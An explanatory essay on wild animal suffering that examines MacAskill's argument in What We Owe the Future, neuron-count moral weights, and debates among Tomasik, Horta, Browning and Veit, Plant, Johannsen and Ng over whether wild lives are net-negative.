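# Wild animal suffering and the value of the future: MacAskill's argument in What We Owe the Future

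## MacAskill's argument and the numbers behind it

Wild animal suffering is the harm that animals outside human care suffer from hunger, disease, parasites, cold, injury and predators. It interests moral philosophers because wild animals vastly outnumber people, and because nobody has established whether a typical wild life holds more good than bad. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism (a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time), briefly presented the problem to a general audience in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Browning and Veit (2025), two philosophers who work on animal welfare, complain that the book gives non-human animals only one subsection of one chapter.

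The book defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities of our time. Much of the case rests on how many people could live in the future. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, about 1,000 people are still to come for every person alive today. But if most future lives were miserable, making the future longer would make things worse, and longtermists would lose a main reason for preventing human extinction. MacAskill addresses this problem in Chapter 9. He is cautiously optimistic about the future as a whole, but much less sure about animals.

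Welfare is how well a life goes for the one living it. A net-negative life contains more bad than good for the one living it, so it is worse for that being than no life at all. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A creature without sentience has no welfare, at least if welfare is a matter of experience. The expected value of the future is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a three-in-four chance of a future worth +50 and a one-in-four chance of a future worth −100 give an expected value of +12.5, so the expected value can be positive even when disaster is a real possibility.

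MacAskill leans towards hedonism, the theory that welfare consists only in pleasant and unpleasant experience. The choice of theory matters a lot when assessing animals' lives. In a 2022 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)*, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that wild animals may live in terror and still want to stay alive. MacAskill agreed that the natural world looks much better if welfare is getting what one wants, but said that on the hedonist view it is "just very nonobvious" whether wild lives are good.

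### From people to farms to the wild

MacAskill begins the chapter with people, and concludes that most human lives are better than no life at all. He bases this on life-satisfaction surveys and on studies in which people reported which parts of their day they would rather skip. He admits in the *End Notes* of *What We Owe the Future* that one study behind his estimate of the neutral point had only 70 participants.

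MacAskill has few doubts about farmed animals. People slaughter some 79 billion land vertebrates a year for food, according to the chapter's figures as reported in Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022). About 25 billion chickens and 100 billion farmed fish are alive at any one time. MacAskill calls the welfare of farmed land animals "decisively negative", and his notes include the example that federally inspected American slaughter plants scalded 440,000 chickens alive in 2019. He also names Bailey Norwood, who disagrees and thinks most chickens raised for meat have lives worth living, though Norwood's co-author takes a different view.

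With wild animals the confidence goes. Most wild vertebrates are fish, and most fish die very young, but how their lives feel from the inside is another matter. What MacAskill offers is a conditional argument:

1. Over the last forty years human activity has probably reduced the numbers of wild vertebrates and invertebrates. He describes the evidence as limited and somewhat conflicting.
2. Wild animals' lives are, on average, worse than nothing. He calls this "plausible (though uncertain)".
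3. If so, then from the animals' own perspective the enormous growth and expansion of *Homo sapiens* has been a good thing.

He calls the conclusion dizzying, and he does not assert it outright, because he does not assert the second premise.

In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future*, however, MacAskill goes further. He had argued in the previous chapter that someone unsure which theory of population ethics is right should act on something close to a critical-level view. Population ethics concerns how many beings should exist and with what quality of life, and on a critical-level view, adding a life improves the world only if that life's welfare exceeds some threshold above zero. In the endnote he applies this to wild animals. Even if their lives are mildly positive, he writes, they are very unlikely to clear the threshold, so we should regard the existence of most of them as a bad thing.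 A reader of the main text would think the argument depends on wild lives being net-negative, but on MacAskill's preferred way of handling moral uncertainty, it needs only the much weaker premise that wild lives are not very good.

### Counting neurons

If every individual counted equally, human welfare would matter very little next to that of wild animals. Browning and Veit (2022) cite estimates of about 10¹⁵ vertebrates in the ocean and 10¹¹ on land, against 10¹⁰ humans. But few people think a day in a minnow's life counts for as much as a day in a person's, so MacAskill multiplies each animal's welfare by its number of neurons, as "a very rough heuristic". He reasons that pain results from activity in certain neurons, so it should make no difference whether a given number of neurons belongs to one human or to four hundred chickens.

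| Animal | Neurons per individual | Individuals with the weight of one human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 billion | 1 |
| Chicken | 200 million | 400 |
| Wild fish | about 20 million | 4,000 |
| Honeybee | 960,000 | about 83,000 |
| Beetle | 50,000 | 1.6 million |

Multiplying by population makes humans outweigh all farmed animals, including farmed fish, by about 30 to 1, which MacAskill says surprised him. Wild fish outweigh humans by about 17 to 1. The combined welfare of humans and farmed animals could still be negative, because suffering on farms may be far more intense than ordinary human happiness. MacAskill estimates that the total is negative if chickens and fish suffer at least forty times as intensely as the average person is happy.

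A simple sum, which is not MacAskill's but uses his ratios, shows how much hangs on the fish. Give humanity a total weight of 1 and let average human welfare be +1 per weighted unit. Wild fish then have a weight of 17. If their average welfare per unit is *f*, humans and wild fish together come to

1 + 17*f*

which is negative whenever *f* is below −1/17, or about −0.06. A typical fish, neuron for neuron, need only be a seventeenth as badly off as a typical person is well off. At *f* = −0.1 the total is −0.7, and at *f* = +0.1 it is +2.7. Farmed animals hardly affect this. Suppose their welfare is −10 per unit, ten times as bad as human life is good: with a weight of one thirtieth they cancel a third of the human total, and the break-even point for fish moves from −0.06 to −0.04. So on MacAskill's weighting, whether the present world contains more good than bad depends on a small number,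 possibly positive and possibly negative, that nobody knows how to measure.

The tally leaves out invertebrates, and MacAskill says in the endnotes that it holds only on that condition. If every neuron in the animal kingdom were counted, "our attention should be entirely focused on nematodes", the tiny roundworms of soil and seabed. Leaving them out may be right, since they may well not be sentient, but MacAskill had to decide that beforehand rather than derive it from the neuron count. He told Cowen that the picture of the world as a whole depends enormously on where one draws the line for conscious experience, and that he had "no idea" whether ants have good lives, if they are conscious at all.

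### How solid is the tally?

The fish figure comes from one species, the bluestreak cleaner wrasse. *Vertebrate neuron counts* (Fabiano 2023), the background report for these estimates, lists the few fish for which anyone has counted brain cells. Rainbowfish weigh about a third of a gram and have 4.3 million neurons, zebrafish have about 5 million, and brown ghost knifefish, at 10 grams, have perhaps 50 million. Fabiano uses the wrasse, a reef fish that weighs 3.5 grams and has about 40 million brain cells, and assumes that half of those cells are neurons. The overwhelming majority of wild fish live more than 200 metres down and weigh 5.7 grams on average. His list includes no deep-water fish, so he chose the wrasse because it was the nearest match by weight.

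If the rainbowfish were the better model, the ratio of wild fish neurons to human neurons would drop from 17 to under 4. If the knifefish were, it would rise above 40. Fabiano's current estimates, which he warns may differ from the printed book, give fish 91.3 percent of vertebrate neurons, humans 4 percent and farmed animals 0.2 percent. That is about 23 to 1 for fish over humans and 20 to 1 for humans over farmed animals. Ray (2017), in *How many neurons are there?*, multiplied fish brain mass by the density of neurons in zebrafish brains and then by population, and got a higher total of between 4.2 × 10²² and 1.4 × 10²³ fish neurons. Eight billion people with 80 billion neurons each have 6.4 × 10²⁰, so on Ray's numbers fish have between 65 and 220 times as many neurons as humans, and the break-even welfare for fish shrinks to between −0.015 and −0.005. These estimates differ widely, but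 fish have more neurons than humans on all of them, and better counting will probably not change that.

The weighting itself is more doubtful. Adam Shriver criticizes it in *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, published by Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies how to compare welfare across species. Moral weight is how much an animal's welfare should count relative to that of other species. Shriver looks for reasons to connect it with neuron counts and finds three worth discussing.

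One argument is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals matter more. Shriver doubts both links. The computing a brain can do also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how far apart they are, how fast signals travel and how soon a cell can fire again, and some of these factors favour small brains. On the second link, people don't generally think a child's pain matters less because the child would do worse on a test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since a person in pain can reflect that it will soon be over.

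Another possible reason is that more neurons produce more feeling. This is close to MacAskill's own rationale, but the evidence for it is poor. Some brain studies link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in a particular region, while others link more pain with less volume in the areas involved. After hundreds of imaging experiments, researchers still can't reliably measure pain from a brain scan under all relevant conditions. Shriver knows of no leading neuroscientist who thinks the number of active neurons alone predicts how much something hurts, and the pattern of activity seems to matter more.

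Finally, each capacity relevant to welfare requires some minimum number of neurons, so a high count might indicate that an animal has more of these capacities. Shriver accepts that such minimums exist, but bees weaken the inference from neuron count to capacities. They have fewer than a million neurons, yet they can recognise objects with one sense after encountering them with another, adapt flexibly to new problems and engage in what looks like play. Shriver argues that if the capacities are what matter, researchers should test for them directly.

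Shriver would keep neuron counts as one ingredient in a combined score. MacAskill's practice can be defended on the grounds that one has to use some measure, an argument Fabiano makes explicitly. He calls neuron count a plausible and quantifiable proxy, "albeit an imperfect one", and concedes that behaviour and neuroscience would often provide a better comparison for any given pair of species. Doing that for every vertebrate is not feasible. Unlike MacAskill, Fabiano uses neuron count as a proxy for intelligence, and intelligence as a proxy for moral status. Without some weighting, a reader falls back on counting all animals equally or not at all, which are also weightings and are harder to defend.

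That is a fair answer to someone who proposes no weights, but a weaker one to Rethink Priorities, which has proposed some. *Weighing Animal Worth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists some of the group's central estimates, including three chickens or eleven carp to one human. By neuron count the figures were 400 chickens or 4,000 fish. With the new weights, the chapter's 25 billion farmed chickens are equivalent to 8.3 billion people, slightly more than all of humanity, even without counting pigs or farmed fish. MacAskill's surprising result that farmed animals weigh little beside humans no longer holds, while his result about wild fish gets stronger. His ratio of 17 to 1 implies something like 68,000 wild fish per person, and at eleven fish to a human they would outweigh humanity by about 6,000 to 1. The weight for carp may not fit a deep-sea fish of a few grams, and these estimates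 are good to an order of magnitude at best. Still, wild fish outweigh humanity even by neuron count, which is among the weightings that favor humans most.

### Paving, preserving, editing

Cowen asked MacAskill, more or less, whether people should want less nature, and even bomb it, if wild lives may well be worse than nothing and there are so many of them. MacAskill answered that he would be "pretty wary of just paving over the jungle" based on such a "nonrobust" evaluation. He worried that interventions could backfire, for example if removing predators led to something worse, and he wanted more research. He also argued, as a longtermist, that "There's a lot of nature, but there's far more future", so anyone willing to follow philosophical argument as far as removing nature should care more about the long run instead.

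Brian Tomasik, who has written about wild animals for years and gives special weight to preventing suffering, draws the opposite lesson. In *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik (2016) claims that most small wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment. Because there are too many of them for anyone to look after, he thinks the best remaining option is to have fewer of them, and the clearest way to do that is to reduce the plant growth that feeds them. He concludes that "loss of wildlife habitat should in general be encouraged rather than opposed."

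He qualifies this more than readers might expect from his title. Burning a rainforest causes severe suffering at the time, but he thinks decades of smaller populations outweigh it. Irrigating a desert for cattle destroys a habitat but increases plant growth, so he would side with the conservationists in opposing this. He later wished he had put "plant growth" in the title. Catching large fish may increase the number of smaller creatures they used to eat.

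Tomasik was replying to Yew-Kwang Ng, the economist who proposed welfare biology, the study of the welfare of living things. Ng shares much of the pessimism about wild lives but advises "extreme caution" and opposes destroying nature, because he expects people eventually to learn how to help animals. Tomasik doubts that people will learn to help insects and small sea creatures. He adds that many people think it is bad to create miserable beings but not bad to fail to create happy ones. On that view, the hope of happy animals later cannot justify miserable animals now.

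It is unclear whether human activity reduces animal numbers. Tomasik cites a report that vertebrate populations had on average halved in forty years, and an index of invertebrate abundance that had fallen by 45 percent. But an average across populations gives a steep fall in a rare species as much weight as a steep fall in a common one, so it doesn't measure the change in the total number of animals. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who broadly shares Tomasik's outlook, thinks humans have sharply cut the number of insects for now but finds the long-run effect much harder to predict, since small, fast-breeding species do well after mass extinctions. One commenter on the blogger's essay objected that a loss of biodiversity is different from a loss of animals, because the species that vanish first tend to have few members.

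The neuron tally is also a problem for anyone who would pave over wild habitat to reduce suffering. By Fabiano's figures, wild amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals together hold less than 5 percent of vertebrate neurons, so paving the jungle would barely change MacAskill's total, which comes almost entirely from sea animals. Anyone who defends habitat loss on land by citing the number of animals affected has to count insects, and MacAskill's tally then no longer applies. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, questions such comparisons, asking how many unhappy ants are worth one happy lion. It concludes that nobody can show the overall balance to be negative or positive, and that habitat destruction is unlikely to be justified, though some targeted help may be.

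Kyle Johannsen, a philosopher who favours cautious intervention on behalf of wild animals, resists paving for another reason. As Fischer (2022) reports in *Two Challenges to Johannsen on Habitat Destruction*, Johannsen grants that destroying habitat would increase total welfare, but objects that it would kill the animals living there. He holds that the duty not to kill normally outweighs the duty to help, except at very high ratios, such as killing one person to save 10 billion. Fischer replies that an animal whose life is net-negative has no interest in continuing it, and so no right that a paver would violate. Only the animals with lives worth living would then protect a habitat, and there may be few of them. In species that produce huge numbers of young, there could be more than a thousand bad lives for every good one, and counting future generations makes the ratio worse still. In a later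 reply to critics, *Defending Wild Animal Ethics*, Johannsen maintains that most sentient wild animals who reach maturity probably do have lives worth living, while conceding that they are a small minority of those born. That would give most habitats some animals with a right not to be killed, but not obviously enough to meet Fischer's point about ratios.

In *Editing Nature*, Johannsen prefers changing wild animals to removing them, and argues that the gene drive is the intervention most worth researching. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a whole population. Biologists can build one with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Johannsen hopes to remove the capacity to suffer from species with many offspring while leaving them able to register injury, much as a permanent painkiller might. Because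 the edit would spread by itself, it would also spare animals the constant interference with their liberty that other kinds of help require. But pain keeps animals alive, and *Will gene drives reduce wild animal suffering*, an essay on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, warns that lowering sensitivity to pain across all animals would change ecosystems dramatically.

Many conservationists will find this discussion beside the point because they think species and ecosystems have value apart from anyone's welfare. Some philosophers treat the conflict with conservation as evidence against the moral theory that produces it. *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals* (2020) describes their worry that if only outcomes matter and wild welfare is negative, then reducing the number of wild animals is permissible, perhaps even required, other things being equal, which looks implausibly hostile to conservation.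 MacAskill's wording leaves room for this objection, since he says that human expansion may have been good from the animals' perspective, and it could still have been bad on balance. Johannsen concedes less and denies that people ought to value harmful natural processes for their own sake. The two sides may also disagree about less than it seems. A rare frog species adds almost nothing to total animal suffering and a good deal to the variety of life, so a pessimist about wild welfare has little reason to want it gone. The real conflict is over abundant species, above all the small fish of the deep ocean, and the case for wanting fewer of them depends on what their lives are like.

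## Evidence from how wild animals live and die

The direct case for net-negative lives is that wild animals die painfully, that they are often hungry, sick or afraid before that, and that most of them die soon after birth. The philosopher Oscar Horta (2010) makes this case in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* to correct the popular belief that happiness prevails in nature. He grants that nobody has access to what animals feel, but he thinks the known facts about their lives support informed guesses. Tomasik (2015), in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, covers much of the same ground in more detail. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, dispute all of this. They claim only that the view that wild lives are good is at least as plausible as the opposite.

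### How wild animals die

In a description Tomasik quotes, a lioness's teeth are too short to reach the major blood vessels in a zebra's neck, so she clamps its windpipe shut, and the zebra takes five or six minutes to die. A gazelle would probably die at once from a bite through the neck. Hyenas tear off flesh one bite at a time. Disease is slower still, and a bird with salmonellosis may shiver, stagger and waste away over several days. Tomasik adds that once an animal is certain to die, natural selection no longer limits how bad it can feel.

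Browning and Veit reply that even a terrible death is short. Predators usually kill within minutes. Starvation and illness can take days or weeks, but the suffering is generally less intense. In either case, they argue, the quality of an ordinary day should matter more to how a life goes overall. In *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, the philosopher Michael Plant imagines a zebra that lives happily for 25 years and then takes six minutes to die. For the death to outweigh the life, each minute of dying must be more than 2,190,000 times as bad as an average minute is good. Tomasik objects that wild zebras live about nine years on average, which reduces the figure to about 790,000, though he accepts that this hardly affects Plant's argument.

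The argument is persuasive for zebras, unless one thinks that no amount of pleasure can make up for extreme pain. It is weaker for animals with shorter lives. An animal that lives a week and takes ten minutes to die has a life only about 1,000 times as long as its death.

Dying may also hurt less than it appears to. Browning and Veit argue that pain mainly serves to make animals avoid injury and recover from it, and that pain would hinder escape during an attack. They mention the explorer David Livingstone, who described being caught by a lion as "dreamy" and noticed his injuries only afterwards. But Livingstone survived, and other survivors of severe injuries have reported extreme pain and terror.

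Browning and Veit cite a 1985 experiment by Lester and Fanselow in which rats exposed to a cat became less sensitive to painful stimuli. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, reversed the effect, so the rats' own opioids were apparently dulling the pain. Because the rats were frightened but not dying, the experiment doesn't show how much pain relief an animal gets while a predator is tearing it open, or whether a starving animal gets any. And since fear seems to trigger the effect, an animal that feels less pain may still be terrified.

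Something similar happens in at least one fish species. In *Stress-Induced Antinociception in Fish Reversed by Naloxone*, Wolkers, Barbosa Junior and colleagues (2013) restrained *Leporinus macrocephalus* for three or five minutes and then injected formaldehyde under their skin. The injection normally makes these fish swim more, but restraint suppressed this reaction for about five minutes. Naloxone, another opioid blocker, prevented the suppression after three minutes of restraint but not after five, so opioids may not be the whole explanation.

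Five minutes of numbing may wear off before a swallowed fish dies. *Being swallowed live is a common way for wild aquatic animals to die* (St Jules, 2024) reports that predatory fish typically swallow their prey whole. The prey probably suffocates in the stomach while digestive juices burn it. St Jules quotes a fisheries scientist's estimate that this takes 15 to 25 minutes, but warns that his sources on how swallowed fish die are not very reliable. The numbing might last longer if the stress continues, which the restraint experiment did not test.

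### Hunger, parasites and fear

Wild animals have to find food and water every day, put up with heat and cold, and live with untreated parasites and diseases. Fear has received the most attention. Tomasik cites experiments in which mice exposed to a cat for five minutes still had memory problems weeks later. He also notes that elk become more watchful when wolves move into an area.

Browning and Veit accept that predators change how prey behave, including where they feed and how much they breed. But the laboratory animals could not get away from the predator, as wild prey often can, and watchfulness may be caution rather than dread, like that of a person who looks both ways before crossing a road. Browning and Veit also doubt that many animals live in chronic stress, because it damages the body. More generally, they argue that a stress response or a disease shows that something is wrong with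 an animal, but that further evidence, such as its behaviour, is needed to show that the animal feels bad.

However, an animal that looks calm may be in pain, because predators pick out sick and injured animals and prey that hide their condition are more likely to survive. The point about caution also applies much better to fear than to hunger or parasites, since an animal with a gut full of worms isn't weighing up risks. Browning and Veit mention hunger and parasites but do not examine them in the same detail.

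They also object that pessimists leave out animals' pleasures. A hungry animal enjoys eating when it finds food, and a cold one enjoys curling up in its den. Many animals play, mate, explore and keep each other company, and one study they cite suggests that birds find singing rewarding in itself. Browning and Veit even suggest that simply being alive feels mildly good, because an animal that enjoys existing will try to go on existing. This is speculative, but it matters because a mild pleasure that lasts all day could outweigh many brief pains.

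Tomasik thinks animals have a will to live that is partly separate from how they feel. If so, they would try to survive even without background pleasure. He uses the same idea to explain why miserable animals don't kill themselves. He adds that most animals probably don't understand death, and that hens in battery cages rarely kill themselves either.

The pleasure of eating is also available only to animals that find food, and a great many young animals never do.

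### Dying young

Most wild animals belong to species that produce far more young than can survive. Tomasik quotes typical lifetime totals of 20 cubs for a lioness, 1,000 young for a mouse, 20,000 for a trout and a million or more for a cod. In a stable population, on average only one of these offspring survives to replace each parent. Horta infers that most sentient animals starve or get eaten before they have had much chance to enjoy anything. He concludes that their lives are net-negative and that suffering far exceeds happiness in nature.

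Browning and Veit don't accept that a short life must be miserable, since a young animal may eat, rest and explore before it dies. They also point out that even if most animals have bad lives, total suffering may not exceed total happiness, because some animals live much longer than others.

How much of a species' experience belongs to animals that die young depends on how long they live and when, if ever, they become sentient. Suppose a fish lays 10,000 eggs and all of them hatch. Two of the young reach adulthood and live for five years each, while the other 9,998 live for one day. The short lives make up 99.98 percent of the individuals but only about 73 percent of the days lived (9,998 days, against 3,650 for the adults). If both adults but only one in ten of the short-lived fish are sentient from hatching, the short lives make up just over a fifth of the sentient days. If sentience begins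 on the second day, the short lives contain no experience.

The total also depends on how bad the deaths are. Suppose the young fish feel neither good nor bad until they start to die, and ignore the deaths of the two adults. The table gives the break-even point, which is the number of minutes of adult life that one minute of dying must cancel out for the total to be zero. If it cancels out more, the total is negative.

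| Time each young fish takes to die | If all the young are sentient | If one in ten is sentient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3,150 | 31,500 |
| 10 minutes | 53 | 526 |
| 1 hour | 9 | 88 |
| 1 day | 0.4 | 4 |

If every young fish is sentient and starves for a day, total wellbeing is negative even if starving is less than half as bad as adult life is good. If only one in ten is sentient and a predator kills each in ten seconds, dying has to be tens of thousands of times worse than that for the total to be negative.

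MacAskill's premise was that wild animals' lives are, on average, worse than nothing. That could be false even if 99.98 percent of these fish have bad lives, provided the remaining lives are good enough to outweigh them. The claim that most lives are bad matters more on views that don't let one animal's happiness make up for another's misery. Horta says he is sympathetic to views that give priority to the worst off.

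Horta anticipated the objection that short lives contain little suffering, and answered it with a calculation about Atlantic cod. He supposes that a cod lays 2 million eggs, that a tenth of them become young fish, that these have a one-in-ten chance of being sentient, and that each suffers for ten seconds before dying. This gives 200,000 expected seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days. For all the cod in the Gulf of Maine, which he puts at about a million, the total is more than 6,000 years of suffering each time they reproduce. Horta doesn't compare this with the million years of life that a million adult cod live through every year.

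Browning and Veit give the two surviving cod 16 years each, rate their lives at a barely positive 0.1 out of 100, and rate the suffering of the young at the full 100. They conclude that pleasure outweighs suffering "by over 8x", but the ratio from their figures is about five. The survivors' pleasure comes to 1,168 (2 × 5,840 days × 0.1), and the suffering of the young comes to about 230 (2.3 days × 100).

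A bigger problem with the comparison is that Browning and Veit weigh the deaths from one spawning against the survivors from all of them. In Horta's example, a female lays 2 million eggs each time she spawns but leaves only two survivors in her whole life. If she spawns six times, total suffering exceeds total pleasure. If she spawns in each of the 16 years, there is about three times as much suffering as pleasure. But the result is fragile, because raising adult welfare from 0.1 to 0.4, still very low on their scale, makes pleasure greater than suffering again.

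Their ratings also imply that a thousand minutes of ordinary life, or about 17 hours, can make up for one minute of the worst suffering. If so, a person could spend a minute of every day being eaten alive, and the good and bad in their life would roughly balance. Few people would agree to this. One could reply that the ratings are for fish, whose ordinary lives may be better than 0.1 and whose worst pain may be milder than a person's, but anyone who says this would need to defend the numbers for fish.

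The evidence on when sentience begins is mixed. Tomasik cites the European Food Safety Authority, which says that most fish and amphibian larvae are not well developed at hatching but develop rapidly. Species that hatch well developed probably have working nervous systems, and the potential for awareness, some time before hatching. Animal Ethics' *The development of sentience in juvenile animals* reports that smaller animals, which also tend to breed faster, are usually better developed at birth than larger ones. This general tendency supports the pessimists, but many fish don't fit it. Browning and Veit suggest that even sentient young may have dimmer experiences than adults.

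### Optimism about fish

In *Optimism about Wild Fish Welfare* (2024), the philosopher Kyle York argues that the overall welfare of wild fish is at least as likely to be neutral or positive as negative. He says that larvae that hatch in an undeveloped state are probably not sentient, and that most deaths occur at that stage. The great majority of early deaths would then involve no suffering, and the lives of the surviving adults could outweigh the rest.

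This is a better argument than the general appeal to uncounted pleasures, because it depends on facts about development and mortality that biologists can study. But it works only if the early deaths are almost entirely painless. If 99 percent of the young in the invented example die before they can feel anything, about a hundred sentient young still die for every two that grow up. If each takes a day to starve, the total is negative when a day of starvation is more than about 37 times as bad as a day of adult life is good. York also needs the adults' lives to be good, which pessimists dispute as well.

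Pessimists also answer appeals to the length of adult lives by comparing the intensity of pain and pleasure. Most people would refuse an extra week of life if it had to end with ten minutes of being boiled alive, although the week is about a thousand times longer. Extreme pain therefore seems to be far more than a thousand times as intense as ordinary pleasure. Pessimists conclude that when an animal lives only days or weeks, a painful death will usually outweigh everything before it. This argument is weakest in moving from people to fish, which might weigh pain against pleasure differently.

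### Can anyone establish the balance?

Plant doubts that anyone can tell whether a zebra's life is good, because they would need to know what its ordinary days are like and how intense each experience is. He compares this with a game in which two friends guess which of two differently shaped containers holds more water. They can weigh the containers afterwards and improve their guesses next time. Animals' experiences can't be measured this way, so two people who know all the same biology may still disagree, and neither can find out who was right.

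Plant also accuses Tomasik of selective counting, because Tomasik includes the zebra's agony but not the lions' enjoyment of the meal. Plant adds that Tomasik uses large animals such as zebras to make the suffering vivid, then bases his conclusion on the sheer number of small animals, which may feel much less.

In his response on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik agrees that many people, perhaps most, would judge a full 25-year zebra life to be good on balance. He doesn't think there is any objective fact about how intense an experience is or how pains compare with pleasures, so the verdict depends partly on one's values. He finds it obvious that a minute of being eaten alive by lions outweighs millions of minutes of mild happiness, but he suspects that most people would disagree and that a significant minority would agree with him.

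Plant answers that this undermines the original claim, because if there is no fact about how pleasure compares with pain, Tomasik can't say that nature contains more suffering than happiness. Plant is right about the claim as Tomasik first put it. Tomasik says it was shorthand for a weaker claim, that wild animals suffer in ways that might persuade even people who give suffering no special weight. Plant's objection doesn't refute the weaker claim, but that claim is no longer that wild lives are net-negative as a matter of fact.

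Plant's scepticism can be taken too far, though. In the invented example, lengthening the time spent dying from ten seconds to a day changes the break-even point by a factor of more than 8,000. So people who disagree about how bad dying is might still reach the same verdict if they knew how long larvae take to die and when they begin to feel. Plant's argument also gives optimists little support, because if nobody can establish that the balance is negative, the same is true of a positive balance.

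### What measurement would take

*Core Concepts* (2023), from the research organisation Wild Animal Initiative, lists much of the missing evidence. Biologists need to find out which species are sentient and from what stage of life, how many animals survive to each stage, what good and bad experiences they have at that stage, and how often. They also need to measure how much each experience affects welfare. Browning and Veit stress that these measurements should come from the animals themselves. One could, for example, test how much food an animal will give up to stay warm.

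Wild Animal Initiative's *Wild fish welfare* presents a 2026 paper that proposes visible injuries and deformities as a practical starting point for studying fish. Later studies would compare these with death rates and with the results of cognitive bias tests, which measure whether an animal treats an ambiguous signal as good or bad. But the animals that matter most to Horta's argument are also the hardest to study, because researchers can only examine the fish they find, and they are unlikely to find a larva that dies on its first day.

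Some help may be worthwhile even if we don't know whether wild animals' lives are good on balance. Wild Animal Initiative suggests that contraception could, in some populations, reduce the number of young that die without changing the population's size. Fewer animals would live the shortest and probably worst lives, and the others would find it easier to thrive. Browning and Veit consider small measures such as vaccination and rescue from natural disasters the least likely to do harm overall. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* concludes that doing nothing is hard to justify whatever one's attitude to risk. If vaccination leads more animals to survive and breed, however, its value still partly depends on whether the additional lives are good. Contraception that keeps the population the same size largely avoids this problem.

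## What evolutionary models can and cannot show

Nobody can follow most young animals from birth to death, so some writers have tried to use evolutionary theory to work out how much they suffer. The best-known attempt is in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), where Ng proposed the field and gave it three questions: which species have welfare, whether it is positive or negative, and how people could increase it.

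On the first question, Ng argues that because brains use a lot of energy, consciousness should disappear unless it helps animals survive and reproduce, which it can do only by changing their behaviour. It would not help an animal whose responses are all fixed in advance, so Ng infers that only species with flexible behaviour are conscious. But flexibility is hard to judge from outside. A goose rolling a stray egg back to her nest will finish the movement even if someone takes the egg away, and some biologists took this as a sign that she acts mindlessly. Ng recalls that as a new driver he would reach out to push in the choke just after seeing that it was already in, so the same test would have wrongly classed him as not conscious.

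On the third question, Ng suggests lowering birth rates. Suppose an animal that reproduces has a lifetime welfare of +2 and one that dies young has −1. If a parent has ten young and three survive, the young have a total welfare of −1 (3 × 2 − 7). If it has five and two survive, the total is +1 (2 × 2 − 3). Ng adds that in a standard model of competing species, lower birth rates need not reduce the population in the long run.

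The example assumes that animals that die young have bad lives. The two reasons Ng gave for believing this were the observed scale of early death, which Horta and Tomasik also rely on, and a mathematical model.

### Ng's model

Animals would still look for food if starving were merely less pleasant than eating. To explain why starving hurts, Ng assumes that enjoyment and suffering both use up an animal's resources, that suffering uses about as much as enjoyment, and that each additional unit of feeling uses more than the last. Motivating an animal with a moderate pleasure and a moderate pain then takes fewer resources than motivating it with a pleasure twice as strong.

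Now suppose that for every animal that reproduces, *n* others fail. The successful animal enjoys an amount E, at a cost of C_E, and each failing animal suffers an amount S, at a cost of C_S. An animal's motivation depends on the gap between success and failure, which is E + S. The total cost is C_E + *n*C_S, because one animal has the enjoyment and *n* animals have the suffering. Ng assumes that natural selection favours the genes that produce the widest gap for a given total cost. At that point,

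*n*E′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling that a little more spending would produce. Making failure more painful costs *n* times as much as it would for a single animal, so it is worthwhile only if it also produces *n* times as much feeling per unit of cost. With diminishing returns, spending produces the most extra feeling when the feeling is still weak. So the more animals fail, the less each of them suffers relative to what the successful one enjoys. Ng called this "God-made fairness" between species.

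On the other hand, there are more animals to do the suffering. Ng concluded that the numbers win, so that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment whenever failures outnumber successes:

*n*S > E

He named this the Buddhist Premise. His proof relied on a drawing of a curve with diminishing returns. He marked the points for two failures per success and wrote that it was easy to see that the two unsuccessful animals' combined suffering exceeded the successful one's enjoyment. He warned that the result was controversial and that its conditions needed more scrutiny.

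### The mistake

The drawing was misleading. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), which Ng himself wrote with Zach Groff, showed that diminishing returns alone do not determine whether total suffering or total enjoyment is larger.

Their argument takes only a few lines. Ng's condition implies that *n* = S′(C_S)/E′(C_E). Putting this into *n*S > E gives

S(C_S) × S′(C_S) > E(C_E) × E′(C_E)

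Each side of the inequality is half the slope of the squared function. Enjoyment and suffering depend on cost in the same way, and C_S is smaller than C_E. The inequality therefore holds if the slope of the square falls as cost rises, that is, if the square is concave. Ng had assumed only that the function itself was concave, which is a weaker condition.

A simple family of curves makes the difference clear. Let feeling equal cost raised to the power *a*, where *a* lies between 0 and 1. Returns diminish quickly when *a* is near 0 and hardly at all when it is near 1. Ng's condition then gives

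C_S/C_E = *n*^(−1/(1−*a*))

S/E = *n*^(−*a*/(1−*a*))

and multiplying by *n* gives the ratio of total suffering to total enjoyment:

*n*S/E = *n*^((1−2*a*)/(1−*a*))

With 100 failures for every success, the results are as follows.

| *a* | Suffering of one failing animal, as a share of the successful animal's enjoyment | Total suffering divided by total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.22 | 22 |
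| 1/2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

Returns diminish in all three rows, yet suffering dominates in the top row and is negligible in the bottom one. Nobody has measured *a* or shown that feelings follow this kind of curve. A rough estimate of *a* wouldn't be enough to tell whether suffering exceeds enjoyment, at least for the species that matter most to pessimists. With a million failures per success, as in cod, total suffering is about 12 times total enjoyment if *a* is 0.45 and about a twentieth of it if *a* is 0.55.

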